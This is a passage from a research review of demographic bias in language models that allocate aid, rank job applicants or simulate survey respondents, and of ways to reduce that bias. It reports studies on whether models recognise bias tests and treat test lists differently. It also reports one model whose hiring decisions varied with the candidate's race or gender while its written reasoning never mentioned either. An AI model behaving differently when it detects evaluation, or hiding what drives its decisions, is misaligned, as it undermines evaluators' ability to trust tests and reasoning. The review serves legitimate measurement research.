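Claude was the most biased of the four models without reasoning, but far less biased than Gemini or Llama with it. A ranking of models by bias can therefore depend on whether reasoning is turned on. Reasoning did not reduce similar associations between non-social words, so Apsel and Jones conclude that its effect is specific to social stereotypes.

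### Rating, ranking and sharing out money

Lukk's FairFund-Bench keeps the models and applications the same and changes the task. It contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in the style of the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Lukk wrote them by hand, using statistics from 1.3 million real campaigns. The claimants' names signal their race and gender, and Lukk chose names that people associate with similar levels of competence and hard work.

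Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did three tasks:

- rate the priority of a single request from 1 to 5;
- rank a list of two, four or five requests;
- divide $10,000 among the requests in a list.

The table compares the other groups with White claimants. Positive numbers mean better treatment, and the brackets give 95% ranges.

| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
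|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The models gave all three minority groups slightly higher ratings than White claimants, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower. The ranking gap for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance, so the direction of the bias clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. The effects were also tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions is equivalent to falling one place in one of every 15 lists.

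### How a disguised test finds a gap

Some of the lists were transparent tests, in which the requests differed only in the claimants' names. Anyone reading such a list could see that it compared races or genders. In the disguised tests, each claimant also had a different story, so a reader could not tell the purpose from any single list.

A disguised test can still measure the effect of a name if the researcher balances the lists. Suppose a model divides $10,000 between a woman and a man. One has had a car accident and the other has lost a job. The model slightly prefers women, strongly prefers accident victims and also favours whoever comes first. These four lists cover every combination:

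| List | First claimant | Second claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, accident: $5,450 | Man, lost job: $4,550 |
| 2 | Man, accident: $5,350 | Woman, lost job: $4,650 |
| 3 | Woman, lost job: $4,850 | Man, accident: $5,150 |
| 4 | Man, lost job: $4,750 | Woman, accident: $5,250 |

The woman gets more in lists 1 and 4, and the man gets more in lists 2 and 3, so no single list reveals a preference for women. Across all four, however, women average $5,050 and men $4,950. Each gender has each story twice and comes first twice, so these advantages cancel out and leave a gender gap of $100. The same table shows that accident victims average $600 more than people who lost a job, and that first place is worth $200. (The amounts are invented, but Lukk's gender lists follow this pattern.)

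To test for racial bias, Lukk used sets of four lists, each with four claimants. Across each set, every race appears once in each position and once with each story.

### Larger gaps in disguised tests

The models divided the money very differently in the two kinds of test.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Race lists split equally (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Gender lists split equally (median model) | 100% | 28% |
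| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

Nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount when only the names differed. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which gave equal amounts on only about a third of the transparent race lists.

Lukk calculated the $121 by averaging the size of each model's gaps and ignoring their direction, so a model that favours Black claimants by $121 counts the same as one that favours White claimants by $121. The result shows that unequal treatment grew in disguised tests, but not that minorities lost $121 or that the models had a hidden prejudice against them.

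Ignoring the direction of a gap also makes random variation look like bias. Suppose each claimant's share varied by about $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race or the general appeal of a story. A model with no racial preference would still show an average gap of roughly $100 to $120 over the 120 disguised race lists that each model received. If the variation were $300, the gap would be about $30 to $35. Equal splits have no such variation, so part of the increase from $36 to $121 may be chance.

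### The cause of need matters more than the name

The reason for a claimant's hardship had a much larger effect than race or gender. Lukk wrote several versions of each request. In one set, the claimant can't get to work because of a car accident, because they put off having the engine checked, or because they crashed while driving drunk. In another, the drunk driver has started counselling.

On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to those who had made an ordinary mistake. The latter received $691 more than people whose hardship had a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Taking steps to change added $795, but Grok 4.20 raised this average with a difference of $3,508. The average for the other 13 models was about $590.

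Unlike the effects of race, these preferences were consistent across models and tasks. They also match surveys in which people consider welfare claimants less deserving if they caused their own hardship. Nobody asked people to judge the same requests, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate the human pattern. The size of the preferences also depends on the instructions. In one comparison, telling the models to consider who was most deserving raised the typical gap between requests with an outside cause and those caused by an ordinary mistake from $165 to $381.

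### The reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether ranking also turns an advantage for minorities into a penalty in other decisions. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests used job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients, with the same 40 names as Lukk. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in lists of four.

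The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three kinds of decision and three tasks. To allow for chance results among so many comparisons, they applied a stricter standard than usual, and none of the 36 met it.

Black applicants still received slightly higher average ratings than White applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring (95% range 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074). In triage, the difference was close to zero. The hiring figure is about half the 0.09 that Lukk found for aid, but the two ranges overlap, so the real effects could be the same size.

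### What the null result excludes

A study may find no disparity because none exists or because the study is too imprecise to detect one. In the first of two checks on this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings to see whether the analysis recovered them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
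| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates were about right, but the ranges for the two smallest gaps include zero. The method could therefore reliably detect large gaps but not ones as small as those Lukk reported.

Second, the researchers calculated equivalence bounds to see whether the data excluded a gap as large as a chosen limit. An ordinary significance test shows only whether the data exclude a gap of zero. They set the limit at 0.067 positions, the gap by which Asian claimants had trailed in Lukk's rankings. The first hiring results were too imprecise, so they added 600 lists. The combined gap between Black and White applicants was 0.008 positions, and the data excluded a gap larger than 0.052 in either direction. This was below the limit, so the hiring rankings passed the equivalence test.

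The study could reliably detect ranking gaps of at least 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either.

The hiring result also does not rule out the reversal that Lukk found. That reversal was clear only for Asian claimants, and Lukk's rankings showed no penalty for Black claimants, but Vohra and Ravikiran's main test and equivalence bound concern Black applicants. For Asian job applicants, the estimated difference between rating and ranking was close to zero, but its 95% range ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations. The study is therefore good evidence against a ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring, but much weaker evidence against one for Asian applicants.

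The instructions also differed, with Vohra and Ravikiran allowing ties and Lukk requiring a strict ranking. A forced choice can reveal slight preferences, as in Rozado's CV experiment.

To see whether the newer models explained the difference, the researchers gave them Lukk's original aid requests. The ranking gap for Asian claimants was −0.064 positions, almost the same as Lukk's, and the rating gap for Black claimants was +0.193 points. Both gaps could be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that the effect depends on the aid requests and not on the models. When the researchers recalculated Lukk's ranking gap for Asian claimants separately for each kind of test, it was 0.050 positions in transparent lists and 0.075 in disguised ones, a much smaller increase than the one for money.

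Pooling the five models could also hide a preference in one of them. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the overall gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points and could be due to chance. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had called back Black-named applicants 1.04 points more often in Gao and colleagues' résumé experiment. If it had the same gap in this study and the other four had none, the average would be about 0.2 points, too small for this study to detect.

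### Position and uneven applications

List order had a clearer effect than race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.18. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap in the rankings, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The models Rozado tested similarly preferred the first CV in a pair. An employer can remove the average advantage by shuffling the list, but an individual applicant may still benefit from their position.

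A test can also create an apparent bias by accident. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the rating instructions were reworded, these applications averaged about 3.0, compared with 3.4 for those with White names. But the same two sets of applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. When the researchers compared the effect of the wording on the same applications, the apparent gap shrank from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.01.

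### Wording that resembles a bias test

Models may have learned how people expect them to answer questions about bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested this with six open models and physical descriptions such as "long hair" or "a moustache". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction, asked a question or left a sentence unfinished. They measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they".

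To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the three probabilities and halved the total:

shift = ½ × (change in "he" + change in "she" + change in "they")

The shift is half the sum of the changes in the pronouns' percentages, with each change counted as positive. If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 20% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is ½ × (30 + 30 + 0) = 30 points. For most of the models, the average shift was about 50 points. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models.

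The shifts also looked larger when Gao and Kreiss counted the pronouns the models chose than when they compared probabilities. A small shift in probability, such as from 55% "he" to 45% "he", can change a model's most likely answer.

Making a prompt look more like a test can also change the question, so the two effects are hard to separate. For example, asking for a "gendered pronoun" is different from asking for any word that comes to mind. Gao and Kreiss also don't claim that the models know they are being tested. A model could produce the same shift without knowing, because text about gender bias uses "they" more often than ordinary text does.

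### Recognising a test or seeing identical content

Models might treat people equally in transparent tests because they recognise a test of bias, or because identical requests deserve identical answers. Lukk favours the first explanation, partly because the models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed only in the cause of need. But the cause of someone's hardship, unlike their name, is arguably relevant to who should get help. A better comparison would vary an irrelevant detail that is unrelated to race or gender.

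Vohra and Ravikiran included a comparison of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In separate sessions, they showed the models the earlier prompts and asked what the purpose was, either as an open question or with a list of options.

| List of four applications | Ranked as ties | Called a bias test, open question | Called a bias test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names from four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
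| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different, names from four races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different, names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The multiple-choice results are unreliable because the question included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as a possible answer. The models chose that answer for 74% of the lists that had no racial or gender contrast, but rarely gave it when it wasn't suggested to them.

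Models tied applicants who had different hobbies, so equal treatment is not limited to race and gender. This supports the simpler explanation of identical content. But the models also called 89% of those lists bias tests, so the ties could have come from recognizing a test. The separate sessions show that models can identify a test when asked, which does not establish that recognition affected their earlier rankings.

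Identical content can explain most of the pattern without any recognition. When four requests are the same, the obvious fair answer is to treat them equally. Lukk's rankings did not allow ties, but models still gave tied ranks in 6.8% of transparent race lists, compared with 0.06% of disguised ones. When the requests differ, the model has to weigh them against each other, and a small preference for some names can affect the result. Grok's unequal splits are harder to explain this way, since Grok, like the other models, was given identical requests.

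Under either explanation, equal treatment in a transparent list is poor evidence of how a model treats real applicants, whose applications always differ. This is probably less of a problem in experiments that show one applicant at a time, as Gao and colleagues' résumé experiment did. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the open question about single applications, none of the models' answers described them as bias tests. Résumés that explicitly state race, gender and disability, like those in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, may be easier to recognise as tests.

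Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models four requests that state the same facts in different words, under names associated with four races. If models split the money equally only when they identify the list as a bias test, recognition of the test would be the more likely explanation. If they split it equally whether or not they identify the test, they are probably responding to the equal need.

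## Prompts, personas and other ways to change the bias

Developers and users can change a model's bias in several ways, but a change that makes its decisions fairer may also make it simulate people less accurately. An instruction to ignore gender might make a model fairer when it acts as a recruiter, but following that instruction in a simulated leader election would mean leaving out something that affects who stands and who wins.

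### Telling a decider not to discriminate

In 2023, adding a few sentences to the prompt seemed to be enough to change the bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2 yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer someone a job. Each question described a person in a paragraph, and only the person's age, race and gender varied. They published the questions as Discrim-Eval, which other researchers later adapted for groups of agents.

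Claude 2 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who were not white than to white men, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. When race and gender were signalled by names instead of explicit labels, the racial preferences were much smaller, and the preference for Black people was no longer significant.

Two additions to the prompt worked especially well. One stated that discrimination is illegal. The other said that a technical quirk had caused the system to include the person's characteristics, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. With either addition, the average gap fell to about 0.15 in log odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of approval into about 54%. A model could also close the gap by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues compared its decisions with and without the added text. The correlation was about 0.92,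 so the model still distinguished between cases mostly as before.

Rewriting the questions in a different style, without mentioning discrimination, changed the size of the gaps about as much as switching between the anti-bias instructions did. Emotional wording, for example, made the gaps larger.

### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions stop working in more realistic prompts. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and had the models decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

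The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The anti-bias instructions stayed in place, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Adding company details increased Mistral Small's race gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

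Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, and the gaps stayed about the same size, which suggests that the models were not simply following the employer's stated wishes. The demand for the top 10% may affect the gaps by making more applications borderline, where a slight preference matters most. Context does not always produce a large bias. Gao and colleagues also named a real firm and its location in their prompts, and most of their gaps were under 2 points.

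Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the race gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also required the top 10%. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions about 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of its network uses to represent each piece of text. If the difference between two groups lies mostly along one direction in these numbers, an edit can remove that direction without changing the rest. The method has four steps.

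1. Run the model on the invented decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues, and average its activations separately for two groups, such as White and Black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction **u**.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, b.
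4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation **v** along **u** until it reaches the midpoint:

**v**(new) = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b) × **u**

The term **v**·**u** is the activation's position along **u**. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages were (9, 12) for White people and (3, 4) for Black people. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the White average is at 9 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.8 = 15 and the Black average is at 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so the midpoint is 10.

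| Résumé | Activation | Position along **u** | Edit | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé 1, White-sounding name | (13, 9) | 15 | subtract (3, 4) | (10, 5) |
| Résumé 1, Black-sounding name | (7, 1) | 5 | add (3, 4) | (10, 5) |
| Résumé 2, White-sounding name | (17, 6) | 15 | subtract (3, 4) | (14, 2) |

After the edit, the two versions of résumé 1 are identical, so the model must treat them alike. Résumé 2 still differs from résumé 1 by as much as before, so the model can still identify the better-qualified candidate.

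A simpler edit sets every activation's component along **u** to zero instead of to the midpoint. In the example, résumé 1 would end up at (4, −3), far from either group's average. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on Gemma 3, the model could no longer give valid answers.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a name can affect them in ways that one direction does not capture. Editing for race and gender at every layer still reduced the gaps in four open models, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The edits changed the models' average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 2's by 0.5, but the scores of the two versions of Gemma 3 fell by 1.1 and 3.7.

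Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this gap even though the researchers had found the direction from other cues, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

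An employer can use this method only with access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model do not have. The researchers also tested only two races and two genders, so it is unclear how well the method would work for age or disability. The edit would probably make a simulator less accurate, because a model that represents men and women alike can't reproduce differences in how people treat them.

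### An instruction and a name filter in Japan

Employers that rent a model can change only its input. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Five models rated candidates from 1 to 10 based on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each presented under 12 male and 12 female names. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was significant in four of the five models.

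The first method was an instruction, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The gap barely changed, ending at 0.14 points. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02, so the instruction might have removed up to about 40% of the original gap, but probably not most of it. The effect also varied by model, and the standardised gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini but grew in Llama.

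The second method, a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder, removed nearly all of the gap. This was bound to happen in this experiment, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions of a résumé, and without it the two prompts were identical. The result shows that the filter caught every name, but not that the models would treat real men and women alike. Their résumés differ in other ways, and a real Japanese résumé of this kind even includes a photograph.

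The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the filtered résumés, so the researchers had to leave it out of that comparison. The identical prompts also showed how much scores vary at random. Even with the models at their most predictable setting, the two scores differed 17% of the time.

### When removing names hurts minority applicants

Removing names can backfire with human recruiters. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a French programme in which the public employment service sent employers résumés with or without identifying details, chosen at random. The anonymous versions left out the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

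In France, minority applicants received fewer interviews when employers could not see names on CVs, although the total number of interviews did not change. According to the research centre J-PAL's summary, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, employers interviewed minority candidates 2.4 percentage points less often than others when they saw names, and 13 points less often when they did not. The gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points.

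This is partly because firms could decline to take part, and the 62% of invited firms that joined already interviewed and hired more minority candidates than those that declined. The participating firms also gave less weight to gaps in a minority candidate's work history, perhaps because they knew such candidates had more trouble finding work. Without names, they could no longer do this. The trial does not show what would happen at firms that discriminate against minorities, which are the firms that anonymous résumés are meant to change. The French government dropped the policy in 2015.

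Many recent models resemble the volunteer firms more than the average employer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, aligned models favoured women and Black candidates and gave them more credit for the same skills. Hiding names from such a model would therefore tend to lower these groups' chances, although it would bring the model closer to equal treatment. Doing so can even have opposite effects on people and models. In the leader elections, pseudonyms were associated with fewer male leaders among the humans but more among Claude's agents.

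### Recruiters with personalities

Another way to change a model's decisions is to give it a persona. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested this with 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each advertisement, they first asked six small open models, without a persona, which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. The share of interviews that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models, but some models' choices depended mostly on the order of the two titles.

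| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral's 1.4% is therefore almost no evidence about gender. Three models favour women on average, two favour men and one favours neither, although the paper's abstract states that most favour men. There is better evidence of job stereotypes within a model's choices. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

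The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. With a very open-minded persona, it chose the woman 95% of the time. The table shows results for some of the other personas. "Segregation" is the share of women's interviews that would have to move to other occupations to match the men's distribution, after adjusting the numbers so that women get half of all interviews.

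| Persona | Woman chosen | Refused to choose | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 6% | 25% |
| Very conscientious | 23% | 1% | 35% |
| Careless | 48% | 27% | 4.5% |
| Anxious | 45% | 25% | 5.7% |
| Disagreeable | 11% | 64% | 14% |

The careless persona spread men and women evenly across occupations, which makes it look the fairest, but a recruiter who picked at random would do the same. Some of its refusals amounted to saying that it couldn't be bothered. The disagreeable persona often refused on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory, which is a reasonable answer when the candidates differ only in gender. But when it did choose, the jobs it picked women for paid much less than the ones it picked men for. With interviews split equally between men and women, the pay gap was about 36%, compared with about 9% without a persona.

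Personas based on famous people also had large effects. The model chose the woman 99% of the time as Mary Wollstonecraft, an early advocate of women's rights, and refused to answer 99% of the time as Adolf Hitler. With such a prompt, the model predicts what someone else would do, so it acts as a simulator rather than a decider. Employers who pick a persona for its hiring rate may get the overall rate they want but also change which jobs women get, what those jobs pay and how often the model answers.

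### Making simulated people less polite

For simulators, one goal is to undo the softening that makes simulated people kinder or more tolerant than real ones. Contrastive calibration does this by adjusting the model's answer probabilities. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to do it with wording alone. They simulated 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and asked them about subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and racial diversity. They tested four changes to the prompt:

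- **Third person:** ask how "this respondent" would answer, with more neutral wording for some questions.
- **Reversal:** turn the question around, for instance by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- **Logic:** tell the model to value evidence and rational analysis.
- **Sincerity:** ask for honest answers and promise that nobody will judge them.

The researchers labelled one answer to each question as socially desirable and measured how much further the simulated people leaned towards it than real people did. On average, the simulated people leaned further towards it with all three models. The table gives the average size of the gap in either direction, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and how much each prompt changed it. A negative change is an improvement.

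| Model | Original gap | Third person | Reversal | Logic | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.314 | −0.065 | +0.012 | −0.051 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | +0.043 | +0.157 | −0.018 | +0.020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | −0.050 | +0.114 | +0.042 | +0.065 |

Only three of these changes were consistent enough across questions to rule out chance. The third-person prompt improved the smaller Llama, and the logic and sincerity prompts each made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Promising not to judge people is a standard way to get franker answers from them, but it made GPT-4.1-mini's simulated people lean further towards the approved answer. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the promise might draw attention to the possibility of judgement, though they did not test this.

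Changing only the question to the third person reliably narrowed the gap in both the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini. This fits the study of benevolence bias, in which models were least biased when they predicted a person's answer instead of giving it as that person. But this correction does not suit every question. The larger Llama already supported gay marriage less than real respondents did, and the third-person prompt lowered its support further.

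On every question that had a socially desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so a prompt that reduces the gap may be correcting the model's political lean as well as its bias towards desirable answers. A more accurate overall total also doesn't mean that the answers for each group are accurate. Of the eight traits in each profile, only ideology and party produced clear differences between simulated groups that matched the real ones, while race and gender added very little.

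A third-person prompt would be a poor choice for a recruiter, because asking what a typical employer would do could lead the model to reproduce the discrimination that correspondence audits have found.

### Richer descriptions of each person

Simulations might also improve with more information about each person, and the most detailed personas come from long interviews. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents based on two-hour interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. That is far better than the within-country results of silicon samples based on survey profiles, but it requires interviewing everyone first.

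A cheaper method has the model invent the life stories. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) does this with models that have had no alignment training. The researchers ask the model interview questions, keep its answers as one person's backstory, and then ask multiple-choice questions about that person's demographic traits. They match each real participant to the invented person with the most similar traits. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which longer backstories improved accuracy on a test of social attitudes. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) uses long, consistent backstories to reproduce the mistaken beliefs that supporters of one political party hold about the other.

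A model needs to be able to reproduce people's mistaken beliefs when it simulates their judgements, but it should not act on those beliefs when it makes decisions itself. An invented life story adds no real information about the participant, and if the model has a stereotyped idea of a group, the story may spell out the stereotype in more detail.

### Training on human answers

Researchers can also train the model on people's answers rather than describe people better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On experiments the model had not seen, the distribution of their best model's answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than before the training. A measure of demographic bias in its predictions also fell by 10.6%.

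Other training data give similar gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, describes a model trained to predict how whole groups divide on survey questions. The distance between its predictions and the real answers was 38% to 54% smaller than with prompting. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), training on data from as few as 30 people made the spread of answers more realistic. But none of the trained models reliably reproduced the original study's statistical results, such as how strongly one variable predicted another, and a demographic bias is a result of this kind.

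Training can also make flattening worse, as Ziaei found with World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Extra training raised the accuracy of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, from 49.7% to 57.9%, but it also reduced the spread of the simulated answers from 64% to 50% of the human spread. In Nigeria, the trained model kept only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% in the rich Western countries. Making the model's output more random did not help.

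Accuracy about individuals can conflict with realism about the group. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes, and nothing in the profiles reveals which people they are. A model that always answers yes is right 70% of the time but simulates a group with no disagreement. A model that answers yes for a random 70% of people reproduces the group's split but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training that rewards correct answers about individuals therefore pushes a model towards giving everyone the majority answer.

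Ziaei recovered some of the variety by sometimes replacing the trained model's answer with one from a model without this training. In a separate test, this method raised the overall spread from 51% to 62% of the human level, but the spread for Nigeria reached only 36%.

These experiments mostly concern opinions, so they do not show that training can restore a bias in judgements about people, such as employers' preference for White-sounding names. Researchers could test this by training a model on part of a correspondence audit and having it predict the callbacks in the rest.

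### The methods compared

| Method | Goal | Measured effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | Fairer decider | Cut Claude 2's average gap to about 0.15 in log odds | Gaps of up to 12 points with realistic context; little effect in the Japanese test |
| Editing activations | Fairer decider | Gaps usually under 1 point | Needs access to the model's internals; cost one model 3.7 points on MMLU |
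| Removing names | Fairer decider | Removed nearly all of the gap in the Japanese test | Other cues remain; widened the interview gap at French firms |
| Recruiter persona | Fairer decider | Moved the share of women chosen from 41% to between 11% and 99% | Frequent refusals; larger pay differences |
| Third-person questions | More faithful simulator | Narrowed the desirability gap in two of three models | Widened it in the third |
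| Request for sincerity | More faithful simulator | No reliable improvement | Made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less realistic |
| Interview-based persona | More faithful simulator | 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers | Needs a two-hour interview with each person |
| Training on human answers | More faithful simulator | Answers 26% closer to human ones in new experiments | Can flatten groups, as in Nigeria |

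## Is correcting a human bias alignment or another distortion?

Suppose Anna and Tom apply for the same job with CVs that are identical apart from their names. When managers at this firm read such CVs, they called back 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The firm then tries a language model, which calls back 12% of the women and 8% of the men. The managers favoured men by four percentage points, and the model favours women by four. (The numbers are invented, and men and women are equally able unless the text says otherwise.)

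There are five common positions on whether such a model is well aligned: fidelity, improvement, equal treatment, corrective preference and difference awareness.

### Fidelity

A researcher measuring discrimination at this firm needs a model that favours men by four points. A model without that bias gives the wrong answer about both discrimination and remedies. Suppose the researcher simulates hiding applicants' names, and both the managers and the model then call back 10% of all applicants.

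| Who reads the CVs | Women called back with names | Women called back without names | Apparent effect on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real managers | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| A model with no gender gap | 10% | 10% | none |
| The model that favours women | 12% | 10% | −2 points |

A model that reproduces human bias against women is better for testing remedies for that bias, because a useful remedy looks useless in a model with no gender gap and harmful in one that favours women.

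That doesn't make every stereotype useful, since a simulated woman who fits the managers' prejudice would be an error. Anthis and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers report whether each bias they find makes the simulation more accurate, less accurate or neither.

One difficulty in judging a model's fidelity is deciding which human data it should match. People give socially approved answers in surveys, so a model that matches those answers may still understate prejudice. Correspondence audits are a better target because employers don't know they are being studied.

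A model can also reproduce some human biases correctly and get others wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that, across 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checks only for known prejudices would therefore miss any that the model shows but people don't.

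The review recommends statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller set of human ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

corrected gap = model's gap in the large sample + (human gap − model's gap) in the small sample

Suppose the model's gap, men minus women, is −4.0 points across thousands of simulated applications. For a smaller set of jobs, the researcher also has real callbacks, which show a gap of +3.6 points, while the model's gap for the same jobs is −4.2. Adding the 7.8-point difference to the model's overall gap gives a corrected gap of +3.8 points, which has the right sign and nearly the right size.

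A simulator that removes prejudice is most misleading when nobody has human data to correct it. Calibrating it with a small human sample has limits, because the sample has its own random error, and the simulated answers reduce that error only if they rise and fall with the human ones from job to job.

### Improvement

The firm's aim differs from the researcher's, because many employers would consider using a model to make better decisions than they made before. If the firm's managers favoured men for no good reason, a model that agrees with them has copied their bias, and that agreement is not evidence that the model decides well.

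This is a good argument against copying the managers, but it doesn't show that the model is better. The model is exactly as far from equal treatment as the managers were, and it turns away just as many capable people, though more of them are now men. To call it an improvement, the firm needs a separate reason to favour women or evidence that the model is better at judging individuals.

A model's judgements of fairness can differ from people's without being clearly better. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had judged divisions of treasure among four pirates. The models distinguished more sharply than people did between divisions that met strict standards of fairness and divisions that met only looser ones. But when the pirates could swap shares, people sometimes accepted a swap that helped someone else and left themselves worse off, while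 the models almost never did. Someone who values generosity would consider the models worse in this respect. The experiment did not involve gender or race, but it gives a reason not to assume that a model improves on human judgement whenever it departs from it.

### What the role settles

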